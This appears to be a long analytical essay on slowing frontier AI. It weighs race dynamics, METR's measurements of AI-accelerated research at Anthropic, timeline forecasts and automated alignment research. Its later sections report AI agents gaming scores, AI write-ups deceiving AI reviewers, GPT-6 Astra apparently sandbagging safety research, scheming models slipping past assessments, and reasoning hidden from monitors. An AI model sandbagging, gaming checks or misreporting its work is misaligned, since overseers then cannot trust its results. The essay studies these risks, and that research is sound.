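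Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the real American advantage is in computing power, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. He estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The US company could use some of its lead to work on safety and still match the Chinese pace afterwards with a fraction of its chips. He also argues that slowing down may lose little time, because safety failures have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

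*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by the group that modelled the waits, also argues that a slower United States would slow China down, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This argument and Parrack's partly make up for each other's weaknesses. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, China can't get far ahead of a slower United States. If it doesn't, the outcome depends much more on computing power, where the American advantage is large as long as export controls on chips hold.

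Both replies are about a slowdown of months. A slowdown of years would require China to take part, and it wouldn't obviously refuse. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives a simple example. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both hold back. If the rival is going to rush, you have reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so you would probably prefer to hold back as well. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so believing that an agreement is impossible can prevent one. The example assumes that both governments believe the risks are about that high. A government that thinks they are negligible has no such reason to wait.

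Even a sincere agreement might not last. Inspectors can find large data centres, but improvements in algorithms are much harder to detect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Progress might be slower during a pause, when fewer people work on capabilities, or faster if AI does the research. Carlsmith guesses that an agreement based on limiting chips could hold for at least a few years. That would be enough for the year or two Amodei wants, but perhaps not for the many years Lifland thinks are necessary.

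Stricter enforcement might make an agreement last longer, but Carlsmith fears that the surveillance needed to rule out every secret project, or the military dominance needed to impose restraint on other countries, could concentrate power dangerously. He considers this one of the main ways slowing down could do more harm than good.

### Benefits that come later

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. If aligned superintelligence could prevent most deaths, many people would die in each year of delay who could have been saved. Carlsmith discusses an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive now and finds that they generally gain from a delay of a few years at most. In Bostrom's analysis, the benefit of waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls during the delay, even if it starts very high.

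About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. If safe superintelligence would end all of these deaths, then to a first approximation a year's delay is worth it for people alive today when it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom puts the yearly risk of death at 2.5 percent, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would instead use the yearly risk that some other catastrophe ends civilisation's future, which Carlsmith puts at 0.1 percent. A one-year delay that cut the risk from AI from 10 to 8 percent would be worth it by both of Carlsmith's figures, 0.75 and 0.1 percent, but not by Bostrom's.

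AI that speeds up alignment research strengthens the case for delay, because researchers get more done in each year of delay. But once they solve the easier problems, each further year probably lowers the risk by less, while the downside of waiting stays about the same. Carlsmith therefore objects to demands for near-certainty before development resumes, although he thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be worth it if everyone could coordinate perfectly.

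*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably bring a long AI winter, and that development might never resume, because progress depends on enormous investment and investors who lost their nerve would be hard to win back. The post treats never developing superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The argument is stronger against a full stop than against a waiting period, during which companies can keep training models and selling access to them. An AI winter would lengthen T by far more than any measure companies have proposed, but much of the money and computing power for automated alignment research might disappear.

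### Whose interests the rules serve

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Amodei acknowledges that some accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage, because it supports regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can more easily afford the staff to write risk assessments and work with evaluators than a new competitor can. Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a company hoping to protect its lead would want.

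Other parts of the plan are harder to explain that way. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that a company that complies with AI legislation should still be liable for harm it causes. A company that wanted protection would more likely ask for a single weak national law and immunity from lawsuits. A waiting period may also hurt the leader most, since it has the strongest model to leave unused, while a competitor several months behind could keep using its own older models for research during the wait.

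## How fast the time left is shrinking

A four-month delay matters much more if dangerous capability is one year away than if it is ten years away. The time left, T, equals the capability distance divided by the capability speed-up, or D/c. Nobody can observe T, but companies' records contain evidence of c. In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside measurements of that evidence so far.

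### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the review, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

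Their main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

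All of this concerns well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them matches progress on real work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning its models score so high that a very good model and a better one get nearly the same result.

The 1.9 compares Anthropic's pace in two periods, so it has to be adjusted to get c, which compares the pace in the same period with and without AI help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80 percent. If the share is exactly 80 percent, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would then be moving at 1.18 times its old pace, so c is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. At that speed, capability progress that would take two years without AI takes 15 months. The same calculation gives a c of 1.3 if the true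 acceleration is 1.4, and 2.1 if it is 2.8. These values of c are all too low if research without AI would have slowed down by now because the easiest ideas have already been found.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that was most important to METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to keep its secrets from helping competitors move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. The evaluators' expectations don't seem to explain their conclusions, though. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

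METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders therefore have an estimate of how much faster capabilities are advancing at Anthropic, but no independent figure for how much AI labour goes to its alignment research.

### Is it really AI that sped things up?

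The cause of the speedup matters as much as its size. If AI is speeding up its own development, progress should accelerate further as AI improves, but after a one-off improvement in training methods, progress would continue at the new pace.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that goes back to 2024, argues for the one-off. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited AI research assistants for that, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they too began to rise about twice as fast. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got the same benefit later. The whole industry did not speed up twice, and its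 pace is not four times what it was before.

This would explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 once other developers are included, since OpenAI had already sped up during the earlier period. METR partly agrees, because it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. It disagrees about why progress is still fast today, but its reasons are redacted.

Anthropic's chart may show a jump as well as a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that the data also fit a sudden rise with Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A company can get a jump by training a bigger model once, even if its research has not sped up. If AI caused 80 percent of the remaining acceleration, c would be about 1.4.

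Repeating the measurement would help to separate these explanations. If Anthropic's index is still rising at about 1.9 times the old rate in mid-2027, despite much better AI assistants, that will favour nostalgebraist's explanation. If it is rising at three or four times the old rate, AI is probably causing the speed-up. But by the time the test clearly showed that AI was the cause, little time would remain to act on the result.

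### Longer tasks and falling loss

METR has also measured progress without relying on Anthropic's records. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially in the updated chart, which includes far longer tasks. A horizon that doubles every four months would grow from one day's work to eight days' work in a year.

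We can't read a value of T from this trend because nobody knows which time horizon makes an AI dangerous. Even the more modest question of when AI could replace programmers is hard to answer from the trend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it's unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough for that, and they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

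Newsroom America reports that the models were also weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction requires this kind of judgment, so the horizon could keep doubling while people still decide what to work on. Their decisions would then limit c.

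The most dramatic figure comes from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece grew by about 2 percent a year before the change and 17 percent a year after it.

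That doesn't mean c is seven. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI president Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research done in the meantime, and used computing power that was already available.

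Eight months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.10, which would have taken almost five years at the old rate. A two-year backlog at the old rate would explain less than half of that drop. But if OpenAI was stuck for much of the period, the old rate is too low a standard, and gw could still be right. If a backlog explains the faster fall in loss, the fall should slow during 2027 as the backlog runs out.

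OpenAI's loss broke with its earlier trend, but the Epoch index and a second capability index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of 5 December about this mismatch. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, but they present this only as a hypothesis.

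Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) counts this among the drawbacks of using loss to limit development, although he considers loss an excellent research tool. He published Anthropic's own loss curve with the article. For estimating c, the loss data are best treated as a sign that something important changed at OpenAI in early 2026. The Anthropic assessment is a better guide to the size of the speed-up, because METR tried to separate AI's contribution from everything else.

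### From twice as fast to superintelligence within a year

Even a c of 2 would only halve T if it stayed there. Cotra gets a much shorter time because she expects c to grow. She thinks Anthropic has needed roughly ten times as much research labour to double its pace, and she compares this increase to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is close to her figure. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, provides some independent support. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, he finds that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate, which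 assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa's estimate of more than double in spring is also a long way from Cotra's tenfold in autumn, so it supports the direction of her claim better than the amount.

The next step of Cotra's argument is that the pace keeps increasing, because researchers with better AI get more done, which produces still better AI, which speeds them up again. The result is superintelligence within a year, which she calls a naive extrapolation. A simple calculation shows how such a short time can arise. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace. Suppose the pace doubles again with each further two years' worth of progress. The next two years' worth then takes six months, the following two years' worth three months, and the one after that six weeks. The total never exceeds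 twelve months, however many periods one adds.

More generally, suppose each two years' worth of progress multiplies the pace by g. If g is greater than 1, the time for all the periods together is

1/g + 1/g² + 1/g³ + … = 1/(g − 1) years.

Real progress can't be infinite, so a more useful question is how long a fixed amount of progress takes. The table assumes that six years' worth of capability progress remains.

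| Change in pace after each two years' worth of progress (g) | Time for six years' worth | Limit on the total time |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles (2) | 10.5 months | 1 year |
| Rises by half (1.5) | 17 months | 2 years |
| Rises by a fifth (1.2) | 25 months | 5 years |
| Stays at twice the old pace (1) | 36 months | none |
| Falls by a fifth (0.8) | 57 months | none |

Even if everyone in this table agreed that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before, they would still expect the same six years' worth of progress to take anywhere from under a year to almost five. Cotra's result therefore depends on g staying high. A single doubling is weak evidence that it will, particularly if some of the doubling came from a new training method or a larger model.

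Under Cotra's own model of research, a second doubling of the pace of capability progress would take much more labour than the first. Suppose half of progress originally comes from larger training runs, which AI doesn't speed up. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast as they originally did for the first doubling, and seven times as fast for the second. The labour needed grows with the square of that speed, so the first doubling takes 9 times the original amount, the second 49 times and a third 225 times. AI therefore has to multiply effective labour by about five for each doubling after the first, and by more if ideas keep getting harder to find. If Cotra is right about the past year, AI has just supplied an even larger increase.

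### Where the loop could weaken

Tom Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three stages, each of which could fail separately. Higher scores on the capability index have to produce more research labour. That labour has to increase total research effort, even though experiments also need computing power. That effort has to raise the index further. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson updates strongly towards an early date for full automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after automation until it reaches superintelligence.

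He now thinks the first stage is much stronger, because a moderate rise in the index brought a big rise in labour. His view of the second stage has changed least. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments. That rules out the strictest versions of the bottleneck argument, which he has seen economists endorse, but he always thought a later shortage was more plausible. A company might handle ten times the labour by choosing experiments more carefully and wasting fewer of them. With a hundred times the labour, most of its AI researchers could be waiting for chips.

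Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training. If much of the progress depends on them, developers will have to wait for a bigger training run to make the next advance, however much research they do on their existing computers. The largest runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites, while the fastest scenario above allows only six weeks for its third period of progress. An explosion that fast would have to come mostly from improving existing models or from much quicker training.

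In the third stage, Davidson counts the gains from reinforcement learning as evidence that research effort produces more progress than he had thought. He thinks sceptics tend to miss that if AI labour didn't cause the recent acceleration, progress must have become easier, which also makes the loop stronger. This is a good point as long as progress stays easy. If reinforcement learning was a single, unusually productive source of improvements, its past gains are a poor guide to what the next source will produce.

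Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked for the shortages Davidson describes. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life". People are therefore still involved in this work, and they may become the slowest part of the process.

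A loop can start without sustaining itself. In the terms of the table, it sustains itself when g stays above 1 without help from faster growth in computing power or staff. A July piece by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its less polished research, discusses an economic model of whether this happens. METR's November assessment gives evidence that AI is speeding up research now, but it doesn't establish that g is above 1. A slowdown in the loop would be compatible with everything METR has published about Anthropic.

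### What the forecasts put a date on

Forecasters often use "timelines" to refer to different events without distinguishing them. Automation of AI research happens when AI can do the work of the people who develop it. Superintelligence may follow soon afterwards or, if bottlenecks are severe, years later. A takeover requires an AI to act, but an AI could be able to take over and never attempt it. T ends when that ability exists, so a forecast date for superintelligence is best read as the latest date at which T could end, because an AI far more able than any person could certainly cause a catastrophe if its aims were wrong.

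METR's report moved some of these dates by years. In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, wrote in an update to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was the end of 2029. Progress in 2025 had disappointed him. On 17 November, in another update to the same post, he moved his median to about the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and gave METR's report as the main reason. His expected time left had fallen from almost four years to just over one. Nine months of that drop came from time passing, and the other two years came from the change in his forecast.

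Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, shortened his forecasts over most of 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he gave about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. By late November he expected superintelligence in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), which was earlier than the dates he had given for those preceding milestones.

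Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. The 6 to 12 months is a period in which takeover could become possible, so it can't be compared directly with a median forecast.

The researcher Ege Erdil is far less convinced that an explosion is near. The table lists his estimates with the others, along with an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that Mowshowitz quotes.

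| Forecaster, and when | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, September | Companies automate AI research | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Todd, November | Near-full automation of research at Anthropic | Plausibly the end of 2027 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Jurkovic, November | AGI | Median about the end of 2027 |
| Jurkovic, November | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 |
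| Kokotajlo, November | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |

These forecasts are only partly independent. Jurkovic relied heavily on METR's assessment, and many others revised their dates after it came out. If nostalgebraist is right about its cause, several of them will have made the same mistake. Even a reasonable model can become outdated quickly. In February, Kwa, a METR researcher, described a simple model that put 99 percent automation of AI research at around 2032. Todd's extrapolation, made nine months later, puts nearly the same milestone about five years earlier.

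Counting from early December 2026 and assuming nobody deliberately slows down, T could be as short as six months on Christiano's account. The superintelligence dates of Jurkovic and Kokotajlo imply at most about a year or a little more. Erdil gives a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion of this kind within the next two years, and his median for full automation is more than thirteen years away. The evidence therefore supports a range from about six months to more than a decade. One or two years deserves serious weight because c is already well above 1 on most of METR's estimates and no one has publicly identified a bottleneck that would stop it rising in 2027.

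## How much AI speeds up alignment research

METR has tried to measure how much AI speeds up capability research, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for alignment research. The alignment speed-up, a, is therefore still largely guesswork, and so is the ratio a/c. The available evidence comes from experiments on particular problems. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes in full one of these experiments, which Anthropic announced in August.

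### Ten problems with a score

Chen and colleagues chose ten ways models misbehave that existing benchmarks measure. For each problem, they picked a small open model (two to seven billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve. Five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the problem in parallel for up to 48 hours.

Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and build on one another's code, but they never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

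The score is the share of the gap to perfection that a method closes. If training raises how often a model behaves well from 40 percent to 85 percent, it gains 45 of the 60 missing points, for a score of 75 percent. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

| Problem | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
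|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
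| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The gains carried over to new tests. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per problem from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison made with Petri, an automated auditing tool. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of tests seems to matter.

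Even the larger models in these transfer tests had at most 14 billion parameters. A further experiment came closer to what companies want AI to do, which is to align its own successor. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, the agent closed 65 percent of the gap across all ten problems. Anthropic reports 72 percent for the version it released. The comparison favours the agent, because it was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, while Anthropic's training had to deal with far more than these ten problems.

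### The comparison with researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. These participants had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

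The people had only one attempt, though. The agents tried about 160 methods per problem and saw the score each time, and the best of so many noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The size of the lead also depends on which people the agents are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six researchers averaged 20 percent. But it also says Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which would mean the best person closed roughly 60 to 70 percent. A team that could pick out its best idea would be much closer to the agents than the averages suggest.

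Starting from a human's idea did not help the agents. Chen and colleagues began 30 runs with a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either.

This result supports only a limited conclusion, because every run began with a survey of research published by people, and the agents mostly followed it. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one published technique. When Chen and colleagues left out the survey in a single run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 percent. The experiment therefore suggests that one more human idea adds little to the published literature, at least on well-studied problems. People had also chosen the problems and the benchmarks.

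None of this gives a value for *a*. The agents needed 6.4 hours to overtake what people had done in up to eight, so they were hardly faster, but they were much cheaper. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130 at the study's rate of $4 an hour each, not counting the chips, while a researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. A company could afford to put agents on hundreds of such problems at once, which would raise *a* greatly if the outstanding work consisted of problems like these.

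### What the scores leave out

A higher score doesn't always mean that less work remains. In an earlier experiment, reported in April, Anthropic tested how well a strong model could be trained using only a weaker one as its teacher. Two researchers spent seven days on the task and recovered 23 percent of the difference between the weak teacher's performance and what the strong model could do. Claude agents reached 97 percent after five more days, for about $18,000. But according to The Decoder, the gains vanished in production, which left Anthropic with hardly any progress it could use in its own models.

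The August methods may have a similar weakness, because nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines another technique, in which developers train a model on documents meant to make it better or worse aligned before they teach it to reason. The harmful documents made the model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, the kind of document the model was trained on made little difference.

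In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, made a broader claim of the same kind. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues. Their methods worked on tests the agents had never seen, but those tests looked for the same ten kinds of misbehaviour in new settings. If a typical fix works only in situations close to those researchers trained for, they will need many more fixes, and each one will remove less of W than its score suggests.

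The fixes may also have weakened the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly did so, but their samples were small, and the check caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. A developer might not accept that in a product, and restoring the ability would take more work.

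Harder problems will also take longer to test. Each agent tried about 32 of the roughly 160 methods per problem in 48 hours, or one every hour and a half. If each test took five days, an agent would need more than five months for the same 32 attempts. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and they are concerned that such slow tests may make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities. Other failures may be so new or rare that no benchmark exists for them, in which case agents have no score to improve.

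So the study is good evidence that AI can make fast, cheap progress on problems where a benchmark can score the result. It can't show how much of W consists of such problems. If they make up 20 percent of W, even agents that solved them instantly would make alignment research only 1.25 times as fast, because the other 80 percent would take as long as before.

### Many papers and one safety assessment

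Before running a new model, a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough, and no single benchmark settles that. Bowkis and colleagues, of Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that an automated alignment programme therefore has to produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. The estimated risk of scheming has to be both low and calibrated, meaning that among models with an estimated risk of 1 percent, about one in a hundred should be schemers.

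Bowkis and colleagues worry that even honest work by AI could leave developers wrongly confident that the next model is aligned. They set aside sabotage by a scheming AI, and also the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, in which case developers at least know they have failed.

This could happen because some of the necessary judgments are hard to check. Developers can't put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the powerful one. They also have to combine many results that may share the same flaw.

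An example with invented numbers shows how much the second problem matters. Suppose developers start with even odds that the next model is scheming. Agents then write ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, and the risk is about 0.1 percent. But if all ten depend on one mistaken assumption about how models work, they may provide no more evidence than one paper. The odds would then be 2 to 1 and the risk 33 percent, and another ninety papers based on the same assumption would not lower it.

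This is why *a* can be low even when AI produces research very quickly. A team that writes a hundred papers instead of ten looks ten times faster, but if the extra papers don't improve the estimate, it has done no more of the remaining work. Checking can also become the bottleneck. If a researcher takes four days to write a paper and a colleague takes one day to check it, the colleague can keep up. If AI lets the researcher write ten papers in that time, the colleague needs ten days to check them properly, or has to give each one less than half the attention.

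Mistakes can also build up from one generation to the next, because each model helps to assess its successor. Suppose that at each of six generations, developers have an independent 5 percent chance of clearing a model that is scheming. The chance that they do so at least once is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent, and a schemer would then help to assess the models that follow. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the error. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. With a powerful AI, developers may not discover the error until it causes a catastrophe.

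Human researchers make mistakes too, which matters because the definition of a compares research with AI help to research without it. If both contain the same proportion of hidden errors, the errors slow both down and a stays the same. Hidden errors lower a only if AI makes them more common or harder to find.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the target model that it is being tested. Later, agents' arguments may become too hard for people to follow.

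Most of this is reasoning about future systems, and nobody has compared the rates of hidden errors in human and AI alignment research, but there are early signs of the problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI write-ups that convinced AI reviewers that an agent had done something it had not, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for exactly that kind of cheating. A reviewer's ratings could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because the runs that cheated and exaggerated had achieved less.

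Cheating was less of a problem in the August study. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. However, the monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and agents may not keep doing this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

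### Three kinds of work at three speeds

A single value of a also hides large differences between tasks. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the field into three parts:

- Empirical research means designing and running experiments, once people have decided what they are aiming for.
- Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt includes the design of benchmarks here, although in practice the people who run the experiments often do it.
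- Direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

The August agents did empirical research and some direct work, but people had already done the conceptual part by choosing the failures and the tests. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to automate empirical research first, because it takes nearly the same skills as capability research. The same improvement in AI therefore raises both a and c, which have opposite effects on a/c. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it is hard to tell whether an AI has made progress.

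Suppose three teams work in parallel, and each has work left that would take six years without AI. AI makes empirical research ten times as fast, direct work four times as fast and conceptual research one and a half times as fast, so the teams finish after about seven months, eighteen months and four years. If developers need all three results, the whole job takes four years instead of six, so a is 1.5. That is slightly less than the c of about 1.6 that METR's November estimates imply, although AI speeds up two of the three teams much more than it speeds up capability research. Making empirical research twenty times as fast would not shorten the job, because developers would still have to wait for the conceptual research.

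The company could move people from the faster teams to the conceptual one, which would help if adding people speeds up conceptual research, or it could manage with less conceptual research before dangerous capability. Cotton-Barratt takes the second possibility seriously. In this view, the main purpose of automating the other two kinds of research is to keep AI systems safe for long enough to automate conceptual research, and automating that would come close to solving the whole problem. Only part of the conceptual work would have to fit into the time left, and *a* would be higher than 1.5 for that part.

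The weak point of this plan is that people would rely on measurements they don't fully understand. Cotton-Barratt warns that researchers may know more about how to train an aligned system than about how to measure whether it is aligned. In that case, the direct work could look very fast as agents raised the best available scores, yet leave a model less aligned than if developers had followed their best guess about how to train it.

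### How to measure the speed-up

The easiest thing to build would be a better test of what AI can do. frmsaul proposes a large benchmark of safety research tasks with numerical results, such as finding a hidden flaw in a model or making it resist jailbreaks. Researchers could use it to decide which model to use for each task, and companies might compete for the top score. It could also expose models that hold back on safety research tasks, as frmsaul notes OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing. A model that underperforms only on safety research lowers a without lowering c, which is the worst combination for anyone relying on the safety loop.

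Such a benchmark would mostly cover the part of alignment research that AI already does well. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which metrics are worth improving, and that it is hard to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest some ways to test judgment. One is to give agents the notes, code and meeting records from a finished research project and compare how well agents and people continue it. Another is to have people from outside a field use agents to reproduce results published after the agents' training data ended. The correct answer already exists in both cases, so evaluators don't have to rely on whether the work looks convincing.

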